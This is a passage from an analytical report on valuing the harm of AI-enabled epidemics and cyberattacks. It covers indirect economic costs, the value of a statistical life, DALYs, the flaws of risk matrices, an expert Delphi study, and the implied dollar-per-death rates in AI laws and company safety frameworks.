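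Counting the same loss twice is another common error. Cutler and Summers add the whole fall in output to the value of the lives lost, but that fall includes what the dead would have produced. For COVID-19 the overlap is small, because about 79% of the recorded deaths in their data were among people aged 65 or over. It would be larger for a disease that killed mainly working-age adults. Adding Bansal's $170 billion of lost earnings to a figure for total lost output would also count the same loss twice. Security spending can be counted twice too, which is why Lukosiute and colleagues included only half of it.

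Dollar totals understate harm in poor countries, where people have less money to lose. Most of the computers infected by NotPetya, for example, were in Ukraine, but its finance minister's figure for the country's loss comes to only about $0.6 billion, or 6% of Halstead and Righetti's estimate of the worldwide loss. A missed vaccination in a poor country may lead to a child's death but hardly changes world output.

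### Does indirect cost grow in proportion to deaths?

The evidence suggests that economic cost grows more slowly than deaths. Walmsley and colleagues report that COVID-19 cost the United States about 20 times as much as the September 11 attacks but had killed more than 200 times as many people by late 2021, so its cost per death was about a tenth as high. If cost grows as deaths to the power c, these two events give c of about 0.57. They are very different kinds of disaster, and the factor of 20 is rough. The USC Schaeffer Center article uses it with a pandemic cost of $14 trillion, although the earlier paper's figure was "a few trillion".

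Medical spending follows the same pattern, but less strongly. The USC team estimated that health care for COVID-19 would cost $20 billion with 65,000 deaths and $365 billion with about 2 million deaths, an 18-fold rise in spending for a roughly 31-fold rise in deaths. Glennerster and colleagues likewise found that output losses from pandemics grow more slowly than deaths.

The table shows what such a relationship would imply if 200 times as many deaths led to 20 times as much lost output. The starting point is Cutler and Summers' estimate of $7.6 trillion in lost output at about 600,000 deaths.

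| Deaths | Value of the deaths at $7 million each | Lost output | Lost output per dollar of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $21 billion | $380 billion | $18 |
| 600,000 | $4.2 trillion | $7.6 trillion | $1.80 |
| 120 million | $840 trillion | $152 trillion | $0.18 |

Lost output grows more slowly than deaths, so it far exceeds the value of the deaths in small disasters but is far below it in the largest. Its tail is therefore thinner than that of deaths. Cirillo and Taleb's exponent for epidemic deaths, α = 0.62, implies an infinite mean if deaths are not capped. If lost output scales with deaths to the power 0.57, its exponent would be 0.62/0.57, or about 1.1, and its mean would be finite. This result is fragile, because if COVID-19 had cost 30 times as much as the September 11 attacks instead of 20 times, the exponent would be slightly below 1 and the mean would be infinite.

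Total harm is as heavy-tailed as the death toll, because the value assigned to deaths rises in proportion to their number and makes up most of the harm in the largest events. Indirect costs mainly add to the harm from small and medium-sized attacks, so the worst events account for a smaller share of total harm than of total deaths.

This pattern might not hold for the most extreme epidemics. If an epidemic killed or frightened away enough people to stop food supplies, electricity or policing, the further losses, including deaths from other causes, could grow faster than the number of deaths from the disease. No modern pandemic has come close to this, so the data behind these relationships can't rule it out.

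Counting costs beyond deaths could raise Righetti's estimate from $100 billion a year to about $370 billion, based on Cutler and Summers' estimate that the total cost of COVID-19 was 3.7 times the value of the deaths. That multiple is probably too low for small outbreaks and too high for epidemics much deadlier than COVID-19.

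## Putting deaths, illness and money on one scale

Righetti's estimate of about $100 billion a year depends on the price he puts on a death. Economists usually base that price on the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount a population is willing to pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Another approach counts the years of healthy life lost and puts a price on each. Which approach is used can affect whether an epidemic or a cyberattack looks worse.

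### How economists price a small risk of death

American estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) rely heavily on pay for risky jobs. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one adds a 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more a year. The VSL is the extra pay divided by the extra risk, or $10 million. This equals the total extra pay of 10,000 workers in the riskier job, among whom one more dies each year on average. The figure is based on the pay workers accept for a small added risk, not for certain death.

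Real jobs differ in more than risk. Dangerous work may also be dirty or remote, and the people who accept it may mind danger less than others or misjudge it. Righetti cites a 2021 review of such estimates with a central value of $7.0 million and a 90% interval from $2.4 million to $11.2 million.

Britain relies on surveys to put a money value on death and illness. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, recommend a "chained" survey, which splits one hard question into two easier ones. For example, a person might pay £500 to avoid a certain injury, and might accept at most a 1-in-3,000 chance of death to avoid the same injury. Together, these answers imply a value of £1.5 million for preventing one death. If the second answer were 1 in 30,000, the value would be £15 million, and few people can tell such small chances apart.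 Chilton and colleagues acknowledge that chaining may amplify the imprecision in people's answers. They also found that published values for one year of life ran from £216 to £230,113, too wide a range to give a reliable figure.

### Official values

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) sets the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $14.2 million for 2025. This is 56% above the department's 2012 figure of $9.1 million, which it took from empirical studies and raises each year for inflation and real income growth.

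The British equivalent was £1.6 million in 2010 prices, according to Chilton and colleagues. That was about $2.5 million at the exchange rate of the time, less than a third of the American value for 2012. American incomes are higher, but not by nearly that much, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in method. The British figure is based on a very small survey from the 1990s.

American agencies have also disagreed about whether age should matter. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that included a test with a value of $26 million for people under 18, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. In its Federal Register (2026) notice, the Commission objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, two of them outside the United States, and that a person's value would suddenly halve at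 18. Under the doubled value, an attack that killed children would have counted as twice as severe as one that killed the same number of adults.

### Counting years of healthy life

A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Someone who dies with 30 healthy years ahead loses 30 DALYs. Suppose another person with 30 healthy years ahead survives with a lasting illness that takes away 35% of full health, the share Cutler and Summers assumed for lasting harm from severe COVID-19. That person loses 0.35 × 30 = 10.5 DALYs, for a total of 40.5 across the two cases. A VSL would price only the death.

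Analysts often give later years less weight. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to judging policies, discounts health at 1.5% a year and most other effects at 3.5% for the first 30 years. The Treasury uses a lower rate for health because an extra pound matters less as people get richer, while an extra year of life does not. The 30 years lost to the death count as about 24 at 1.5%, and about 18 at 3.5%.

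The price of a DALY is even less settled than the price of a death. If a death means 30 lost years of life, the American VSL of $14.2 million works out to about $473,000 per DALY. Righetti's appendix lists a preferred method, which he doesn't use for his result, that values a year of life at $100,000, or $3 million per death. British officials usually price the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in perfect health. Gaining a QALY is close to avoiding a DALY. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025) gives £70,000 per QALY for government policy, but £20,000 to £30,000 for most decisions by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service.

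Counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the value placed on saving older people. At $473,000 per DALY, preventing the death of someone with ten years left is worth $4.7 million, a third of the full VSL. American agencies have avoided such adjustments since 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a lower value for people over 65 and caused an outcry. The Regulatory Policy Committee also notes that QALYs can undervalue treatment for disabled people who may never reach "perfect health".

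### An epidemic compared with a cyberattack

Take an epidemic that kills 10,000 people, the smallest that Righetti's model counts. Each victim loses 30 years of life, and another 20,000 people survive with the lasting illness described above, for a total of 510,000 DALYs. The comparison is a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and injures nobody, using Halstead and Righetti's figure for a worse version of the 2017 worms. (The numbers for the epidemic's survivors are invented.)

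| Method | Epidemic | Cyberattack | Worse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALYs, without a price | 510,000 | 0 | Epidemic |
| Deaths at $14.2 million each | $142 billion | $100 billion | Epidemic |
| Deaths at $8.75 million each, Righetti's value | $88 billion | $100 billion | Cyberattack |
| DALYs at $473,000 each | $241 billion | $100 billion | Epidemic |
| DALYs at $100,000 each | $51 billion | $100 billion | Cyberattack |

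If only deaths count, the epidemic and the cyberattack switch order at $10 million per death, which lies between two values that American analysts might reasonably use. If the victims were older, with only ten years left each, and nobody suffered lasting illness, the epidemic would cost $47 billion even at the higher price per DALY. Counting the epidemic's lost output would raise its cost relative to the cyberattack's, because the table includes business losses only for the cyberattack.

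The choice of method doesn't matter for much larger epidemics. Righetti's average epidemic, with 2.5 million deaths, is worse than the $100 billion cyberattack if each death is valued above $40,000, and every value he considers is far higher.

Within a single ransomware attack on a hospital, the way deaths are valued can also reverse whether deaths or lost revenue is the larger harm. At $14.2 million per death, the roughly 0.6 extra Medicare deaths per hospital far outweigh the $1.5 million in lost revenue. But many of the patients were old and very ill. If each would otherwise have lived one more healthy year, the loss is 0.6 DALYs, worth $60,000 to $280,000. The deaths would outweigh the lost revenue only if each patient lost at least five healthy years at the higher price per DALY, or 25 at the lower one.

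### The price of a death in Righetti's model

Righetti's report and its web summary seem to value deaths differently. The report equates 12,000 expected deaths a year with about $100 billion, or about $8 million each, while the summary equates about 10,000 with $120 billion, or $12 million each.

In Appendix 2.8 of the report, Righetti starts from a statement by the White House budget office that most agencies use between $5 million and $9 million. He takes $7 million as the value in 2020 and adjusts it for inflation to $8.75 million. That is well below the Department of Transportation's figures, which were already $11.6 million for 2020.

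He then adds $0.57 million per death for lost economic output, based on the relationship that Glennerster and colleagues found between pandemic deaths and output. The total is $9.32 million per death, or about $23 trillion for an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. The calculation seems to combine two years of lost output with one year of deaths, which would make the $0.57 million about twice as high as it should be, but that amount is only 6% of the total. He includes nothing for survivors' illness, lost schooling or anxiety.

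At $9.32 million each, 12,000 deaths come to $112 billion, or $105 billion without lost output. Either total could have been rounded to "about $100 billion", so the headline figure alone doesn't show whether it includes lost output.

Rounding may also explain why the web summary appears to value each death at $12 million. The summary gives a rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%, compared with 0.15% to 1.0% in the report. An increase of 0.5 percentage points, multiplied by 2.5 million deaths, is 12,500 deaths a year, worth $117 billion at $9.32 million each. Rounding these figures to 10,000 deaths and $120 billion would give $12 million per death.

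The appendix also seems to contain leftovers from an earlier draft. One heading gives the VSL as $3 million, and the text below it values 2.5 million deaths at $9 trillion. That total fits $3 million plus $0.57 million per death, but not the $8.75 million Righetti says he chose.

The next table shows the cost of the same 12,000 deaths under the Department of Transportation's value and the alternatives in Righetti's appendix. Each total includes $0.57 million per death for lost output.

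| Value of one death | Basis | Cost of 12,000 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million | U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025 | $177 billion |
| $8.75 million | Righetti's choice | $112 billion |
| $7 million | Review of VSL estimates, 2021 | $91 billion |
| $3 million | $100,000 for each of 30 years | $43 billion |
| $1.5 million | Four times average world consumption, for each of 30 years | $25 billion |
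| $1.3 million | VSL scaled to income, as Glennerster and colleagues do | $22 billion |

The highest total is eight times the lowest, although the number of deaths is the same in every row. Righetti concludes that the added risk would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he puts at $100 billion. Only the top two rows reach that dollar threshold.

### From small risks to catastrophes

The VSL is estimated from small risks and may not apply to large ones. A VSL of $14.2 million means that an average person would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. At the same rate, they would pay $1.42 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk, which is far more than most people have. The amount people can pay per unit of risk must therefore fall as the risk grows, while the amount they would demand to accept it should rise. Many would accept no sum for certain death. Multiplying $14.2 million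 by 8 billion people gives about $114,000 trillion, roughly 1,000 times the world's yearly output, so the total can't be an amount people could pay.

This objection matters little for yearly estimates of expected harm. Averaged over the world's population, 12,000 deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 670,000 per person, worth around $13 at Righetti's VSL. Even in an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, the average risk is 1 in 3,200, close to the risks of dangerous jobs. The objection becomes serious when an attack could kill more than about one person in 100.

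A harder problem is that deaths in an epidemic happen together. At a fixed price per death, 12,000 deaths every year are as bad as 2.5 million deaths once every 208 years. Pay for risky jobs can't show whether people agree, because one worker's death leaves hospitals, food supplies and most families intact. People might pay more to prevent deaths that strike whole communities at once, in which case the VSL understates the harm of a large epidemic. Estimating how much more would require surveying people about such events directly.

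### Rich and poor victims

The VSL rises with income because richer people can pay more for safety. The Department of Transportation uses this relationship to update one national value, but applying it between countries has disturbing results. Righetti's appendix gives output per person as $54,498 in high-income countries and $920 in low-income ones. If the VSL rose in proportion, one death in a rich country would count as much as 59 deaths in a poor one.

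Righetti avoids this by valuing every death at the American figure of $8.75 million. Critics could reply that this sum is about 9,500 years of output per person in a low-income country, and that people there would rather spend the money on other things. That is a reason not to use the figure to set a poor country's health budget, but a much weaker reason to treat an attack as less severe because its victims were poor.

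Money losses have the same bias. In an example from the appendix, people in low- and lower-middle-income countries lose 10% of their income and everyone else loses nothing. The total loss is 0.8% of world output, but the average person loses 5.2% of their income. Righetti suggests raising economic damage by about 25% to correct for this, based on data from earlier pandemics and COVID-19, but he leaves the correction out of his result.

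### Harms without a price

DALYs can include anxiety or depression that amounts to an illness, but not ordinary fear, lost trust or public disorder. Analysts can add the money that frightened people stop spending, as Walmsley and colleagues did for COVID-19. Two attacks with the same deaths, illness and lost output would score the same even if only one led to riots or the fall of a government.

The value of a society's future is even harder to express in money. The VSL measures what living people would pay to reduce their own risk, so it leaves out people who would never be born. This omission hardly matters for limited attacks, but it means that an attack that killed everyone would count as only twice as bad as one that killed half of humanity, although only the first would certainly end human history. Weitzman addresses the gap by assigning a finite value to avoiding the end of civilization,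 but that value is a judgment that no market or survey supports.

A recent US dispute shows the risk of leaving a harm without a dollar value. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone in its air pollution rules. The agency considered its past valuations too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law (*EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). An EPA spokeswoman told The New York Times that "not monetizing does not equal not considering" (*E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution*, 2026). But W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's valuation method, called using a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented" (Carrier Management, 2026).

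When the dollar value of a death is uncertain, using a range of values is better than leaving deaths out. Even at the lowest value in Righetti's appendix, 12,000 deaths come to $16 billion a year, so a dollar total without them would understate the harm by at least that much.

Anterola and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring biological harm in casualties. They allow converting casualties to dollars with the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, but consider this extra step contestable. Their approach works for comparing biological attacks with each other, but it doesn't help a government decide how to divide spending between preventing epidemics and preventing cyberattacks.

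For such decisions, HM Treasury advises calculating a "switching value", the value an assumption would need to take to change the conclusion. Suppose a safeguard would cost $150 billion a year and prevent the 12,000 expected deaths, which Righetti's method values at $112 billion. It is worth the cost only if the unpriced harms it would also prevent, such as fear, disorder and lasting damage to society, total at least $38 billion a year. Officials can then debate whether they do without first agreeing on an exact price for each.

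## Severity ratings, risk matrices and legal thresholds

Putting a monetary value on every harm takes data that officials often lack and judgments they may not want to defend. Many governments, companies and lawmakers therefore sort harms into broad categories. They rate an event "moderate" or "catastrophic", or ask only whether it would cross a fixed threshold, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

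### How the UK rates national risks

An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring the distance between them, so a severity rating of 4 is worse than a 3 by an unspecified amount. A risk matrix combines two ordinal scales, one for severity and one for likelihood, and places each risk in the cell where its two levels meet.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) uses a matrix to compare most of its 89 risks, which range from floods to cyberattacks. Departments score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, the register's word for severity. The table shows the likelihood bands and two of the example impact measures.

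| Level | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | Limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | Moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | Significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions | Above 25% |

The UK government published a new edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, in July 2026, and it seems to keep these bands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the new edition's "moderate" level as up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. The register rates cyberattacks on data centers, water systems and the police as moderate, with a likelihood of 5% to 25%.

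Officials compiling the register score seven kinds of impact, including disruption to essential services, public outrage and damage to international relations, and then combine the scores. They score a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, the worst plausible version after they set aside highly unlikely variations. For a heavy-tailed risk, those variations may account for most of the expected harm. The register can therefore help planners prepare for a bad event, but its ratings are a poor guide to the average harm.

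The likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within two years for attacks, or within five years for accidents and natural hazards. The government uses the shorter period because malicious threats change faster. A 10% chance therefore equals about 5.1% a year for an attack but 2.1% a year for a flood, although both would appear in the same column.

A risk's rating can also change abruptly between editions. The 2025 matrix put a failure of the water supply in the lowest impact level. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts it in the highest, because further analysis found much larger effects on essential services. The 2025 rating was therefore a weak basis for ranking this risk against others.

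### Unlike risks in one cell

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known criticism of these grids. It shows that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Both problems arise with the British bands.

In the risk matrix cell for 41 to 200 deaths and a likelihood of 1% to 5%, expected deaths range from 0.41 (1% of 41) to 10 (5% of 200), so two risks with the same rating can differ 24-fold.

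A risk matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order when they lie near the edges of their cells. Suppose a chemical attack has a 6% chance of happening and would kill 45 people, while a bombing has a 4.9% chance and would kill 195. Both are at impact level 3, but the chemical attack is at likelihood level 4 and the bombing at level 3. The matrix ranks the chemical attack as the greater risk, although its expected toll is 2.7 deaths and the bombing's is 9.6. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a matrix from an American military standard that reverses the order of two fuel leaks in the same way.

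Part of the problem is that someone has to choose the boundaries between severity levels, as eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out. If one level ends at 200 deaths and the next runs from 201 to 1,000, attacks that kill 200 and 201 people get different ratings, while attacks that kill 201 and 1,000 get the same one. Adding more levels would reduce these errors but not eliminate them.

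The top impact level has no upper bound, so the error there has no limit. Suppose one attack would kill 2,000 people, another would kill 20 million, and each has a 0.5% chance of happening within two years. Both belong in the cell for impact 5 and likelihood 2, but the expected toll is 10 deaths for the smaller attack and 100,000 for the larger, a 10,000-fold difference.

Each step up the British scale multiplies deaths by about five. If the steps continued at that rate, the scale would need six more levels to reach the UK's population of almost 70 million, and an attack that killed 20 million people would be at level 11.

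The top row of the 2025 matrix already contains very different events, including a pandemic and large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In the 2026 edition, 2,001 casualties are enough to reach level 5, while in the pandemic scenario up to half the population, or about 35 million people, falls ill.

A worldwide version of this scale would not help resolve the disputes over pandemic-class attacks. Righetti's model starts at 10,000 deaths, so every epidemic in it would rate level 5, whether deaths were capped at 10 million or 8 billion.

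### Arithmetic with scores

People often average ordinal scores or multiply them together, as if each step on the scale added the same amount of harm. An older version of the UK government's risk register, the *National risk register of civil emergencies*, calculated a risk's overall impact by averaging five scores, including those for deaths, illness and economic harm. A contained attack that scored 5 for deaths, 5 for illness and 1 on the other three measures would average 2.6 and rank below an event that scored 3 on everything. If deaths were scored using the 2025 bands, the attack in this example could kill more than 1,000 people and still rank below an event that killed between 41 and 200.

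The 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions, which would avoid this result. But the government still averages scores when it combines some risks into groups to protect sensitive information, because it plots each group at the average of its members' scores. A group with one attack that kills five people (level 1) and another that kills 5,000 (level 5) would appear at impact 3, even though the average toll is about 2,500 deaths, well inside level 5.

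The averages come out low because each step up the scale multiplies harm. Averaging the scores therefore gives roughly the geometric mean of the harm. This is close to the harm of a typical event and leaves out most of the effect of the largest ones. For the pair of attacks above, the geometric mean is the square root of 5 × 5,000, or about 158 deaths, which is level 3.

Multiplying impact and likelihood scores, another common shortcut, also distorts the ranking. On the British scales, one step up on either axis raises expected deaths about fivefold. A risk at impact 1 and likelihood 5 therefore has roughly the same expected deaths as one at impact 3 and likelihood 3, but the products are 5 and 9. Adding the scores, which is correct for scales built this way, gives 6 for both.

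### The case for matrices

Matrices remain popular because they are quick. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who accepts many of Cox's points, argues that they prompt useful discussion, keep a workshop on track and show complicated information in one picture. He thinks the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. He also objects that critics often judge a matrix apart from the information fed into it, which he compares to judging a drug by a laboratory test of its lethal dose.

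Broad severity ratings are reasonable where the data are thin. An official who knows only that an attack might kill between 50 and 150 people loses little by calling it level 3, and an exact figure would suggest false precision. Broad ratings also suit the purpose of the British register. Emergency planners prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or power cuts, and they can use a scenario's position on the grid to judge roughly which capabilities they need.

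Neither argument justifies leaving the top level open-ended. Dividing it into more levels would not lengthen a workshop or require more precise data, because each new level could still span a factor of five or ten. Someone who can't say whether an attack would kill 2 million or 5 million people may still be confident that it would kill far more than 2,000.

Logarithmic levels of this kind are the simplest fix, and the British scale already uses them below its top level. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that the scales are non-linear so that very large and very small risks fit on one grid. Another fix is to estimate how likely each level is for a given risk, instead of assigning the risk a single level.

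### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used probabilities for each level to compare 24 risks from AI. Like SaferAI's work on cyber damage, it was a Delphi study. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and surveyed them three times between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

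Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years. The research group MIT FutureTech published the results online and gives the full definitions, which cover ten kinds of harm. The table shows two of these kinds.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
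| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

The other eight kinds of harm include damage to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. If an event could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that any kind reached.

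The category closest to AI-enabled attacks is "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers malware, chemical and biological weapons, autonomous weapons and other deliberate uses of AI to cause mass harm. The experts gave it a 21.0% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), and a 12% chance if they took "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% chose this category, more than chose any other.

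The probabilities are more informative than the average severity scores that Saeri and colleagues calculated from them.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

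False information has an average severity rating only 0.05 points below those of weapons and cyberattacks, but its chance of catastrophe is about 8 percentage points lower. A risk that experts considered incapable of catastrophe could even average 3.5, if they split their points equally between "substantial" and "severe".

Averages on this scale are hard to interpret for the same reason as averages of the British scores. Suppose experts think a $10 million loss (level 3) and a $1 trillion loss (level 5) are equally likely. The average score is 4, which covers losses of $100 million to $10 billion, but the average loss is about $500 billion.

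### How much weight the 21% can bear

The 21% figure is much higher than Righetti's model would suggest for epidemics alone. In his scenario where AI helps with laboratory work and planning, the chance of an epidemic is 1.05% a year, or about 5% over five years. Roughly half of his epidemics kill more than a million people, so the five-year chance of one that deadly is about 2.6%. The figures are compatible because the Delphi study's category also includes cyberattacks and military weapons, and financial or political harm can count as catastrophic. But the 21% figure doesn't separate the chance of a million deaths from the chance of a $100 billion loss.

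The question is also ambiguous about whether the harm "to occur" from each risk over five years means the worst single event or the total. Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that AI adds $67.9 billion of cybercrime a year, or about $340 billion over five years. If the question means the total, ordinary fraud and hacking would be catastrophic without any unusually large attack. The average of 21% suggests that most experts did not answer this way. But if one in ten did, and put all 100 points on the top level, they would account for almost half of the 21%.

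The levels also have a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". During testing, the researchers raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the upper end of "severe" at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. Most of Halstead and Righetti's range for a destructive worm today, $10 billion to $150 billion, falls in this gap.

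Saeri and colleagues describe their results as a summary of expert belief, not as tested probabilities. Some experts had nominated themselves, and each rated severity only for the risks they knew well, which may be the ones that worry them most. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than successful forecasters do, as happened in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The study's ranking of risks is therefore better supported than its percentages.

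The top severity level in this study also has no upper limit. If catastrophic harm always meant deaths, a 21% chance of it would imply at least 210,000 expected deaths over five years. The figure could be several thousand times as high if the experts had human extinction in mind. Adding levels at 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion deaths would have shown how the experts' probabilities fall as the death toll rises.

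### Definitions in law and company policy

A legal threshold is the simplest severity scale, with only two levels. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to address catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues (July 2026) summarize as risks that contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. Anterola and colleagues expect AI to add $49.65 billion a year in losses from phishing, email fraud and other common crime, but these would not reach the threshold because each theft is small. The restriction to property may also exclude some single attacks. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about $2.5 billion, but much of that was lost production, which a court might not treat as property damage.

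The Tokyo subway attack would probably have counted, if "serious injury" covers its 54 severely affected survivors. The British register would rate the same attack at level 2 by deaths but level 5 by casualties.

AI companies use several definitions of their own. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti's figure of $100 billion is at the bottom of that range. OpenAI's thresholds are at least 100 times higher than the laws' for economic damage and perhaps 20 to 100 times higher for casualties, so an attack could count as catastrophic under California law but not as severe under OpenAI's framework.

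OpenAI does not test its models directly against this definition. Its cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, and the lower one includes automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 refers to help that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the better basis in principle, but the threshold does not quantify "severe". According to Anterola and colleagues, a model could reach OpenAI's lower threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

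Anthropic's upper biological threshold refers to harm far beyond that of COVID-19, but the company has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy mentioned destructive cyberattacks without setting one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but it has not committed to adding safeguards in response to any result.

### The price of a death implied by a threshold

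A definition that sets one threshold in victims and another in money makes the two equally serious. Dividing the money by the number of victims gives an implied exchange rate, which for the American laws is $20 million per person ($1 billion divided by 50).

| Definition | People | Money | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
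| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| UK register, start of impact level 5 | More than 1,000 killed | £10 billion | £10 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic harm | More than 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The implied values differ by a factor of about 1,000. The legal figure of $20 million is 41% above the U.S. Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, and the laws apply it to serious injuries as well as deaths. At the department's value, 50 deaths come to $710 million, compared with the laws' $1 billion threshold for economic damage, so the threshold for deaths is slightly stricter.

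The British rate also changes along the scale, because each step up multiplies deaths by five and costs by ten. It is £1.25 million per death at the boundary between levels 1 and 2, where eight deaths correspond to £10 million, and it doubles at each higher boundary.

In the Delphi study, a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and harms nobody has the same severity rating as a pandemic that kills a million people. This implies a value of $100,000 per death, less than a hundredth of the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. At the Department's value, a million deaths would be worth $14.2 trillion. Experts who followed the study's definitions could therefore reach "catastrophic" much more easily through economic damage than through deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions at each level may not be equivalent, and give the example of a permanent authoritarian regime,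 which might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

Lawmakers and researchers may not have intended these exchange rates, since they tend to choose a round number for each kind of harm separately. The rates still affect which attacks count. A definition with a low money threshold will include mostly cyberattacks, while one with a low death threshold will include more chemical and biological attacks.

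### A billion dollars or a trillion

Under the American laws, an incident that does $1.1 billion of property damage and one that does $1 trillion are both catastrophic, because the laws set only a minimum. This is enough to decide whether a legal duty applies, and a single threshold is easier for companies to follow and for courts to enforce than an estimate of expected harm.

A legal damage threshold becomes misleading if companies or regulators measure risk by the chance of crossing it. Suppose a developer faces a 10% yearly chance of contributing to a $1 billion incident and a 1% chance of contributing to a $1 trillion incident, both of which would cross the threshold, and can afford a safeguard against only one. Halving the chance of the smaller incident cuts the probability of crossing the threshold by 5 percentage points and prevents $50 million of expected harm a year. Halving the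 chance of the larger one cuts that probability by only half a point but prevents $5 billion. Judged by the chance of crossing the threshold, the safeguard against the smaller incident looks ten times better, although it prevents only a hundredth as much expected harm.

As with death tolls, estimates at several thresholds would correct this while keeping clear cutoffs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer puts the yearly chance of damage above $1 billion at 10%, above $10 billion at 3%, above $100 billion at 1% and above $1 trillion at 0.3%. The estimate at $1 billion alone implies expected harm of at least $100 million a year. Counting each incident at the highest threshold it passes raises that minimum to about $4 billion, three-quarters of which comes from incidents above $1 trillion.
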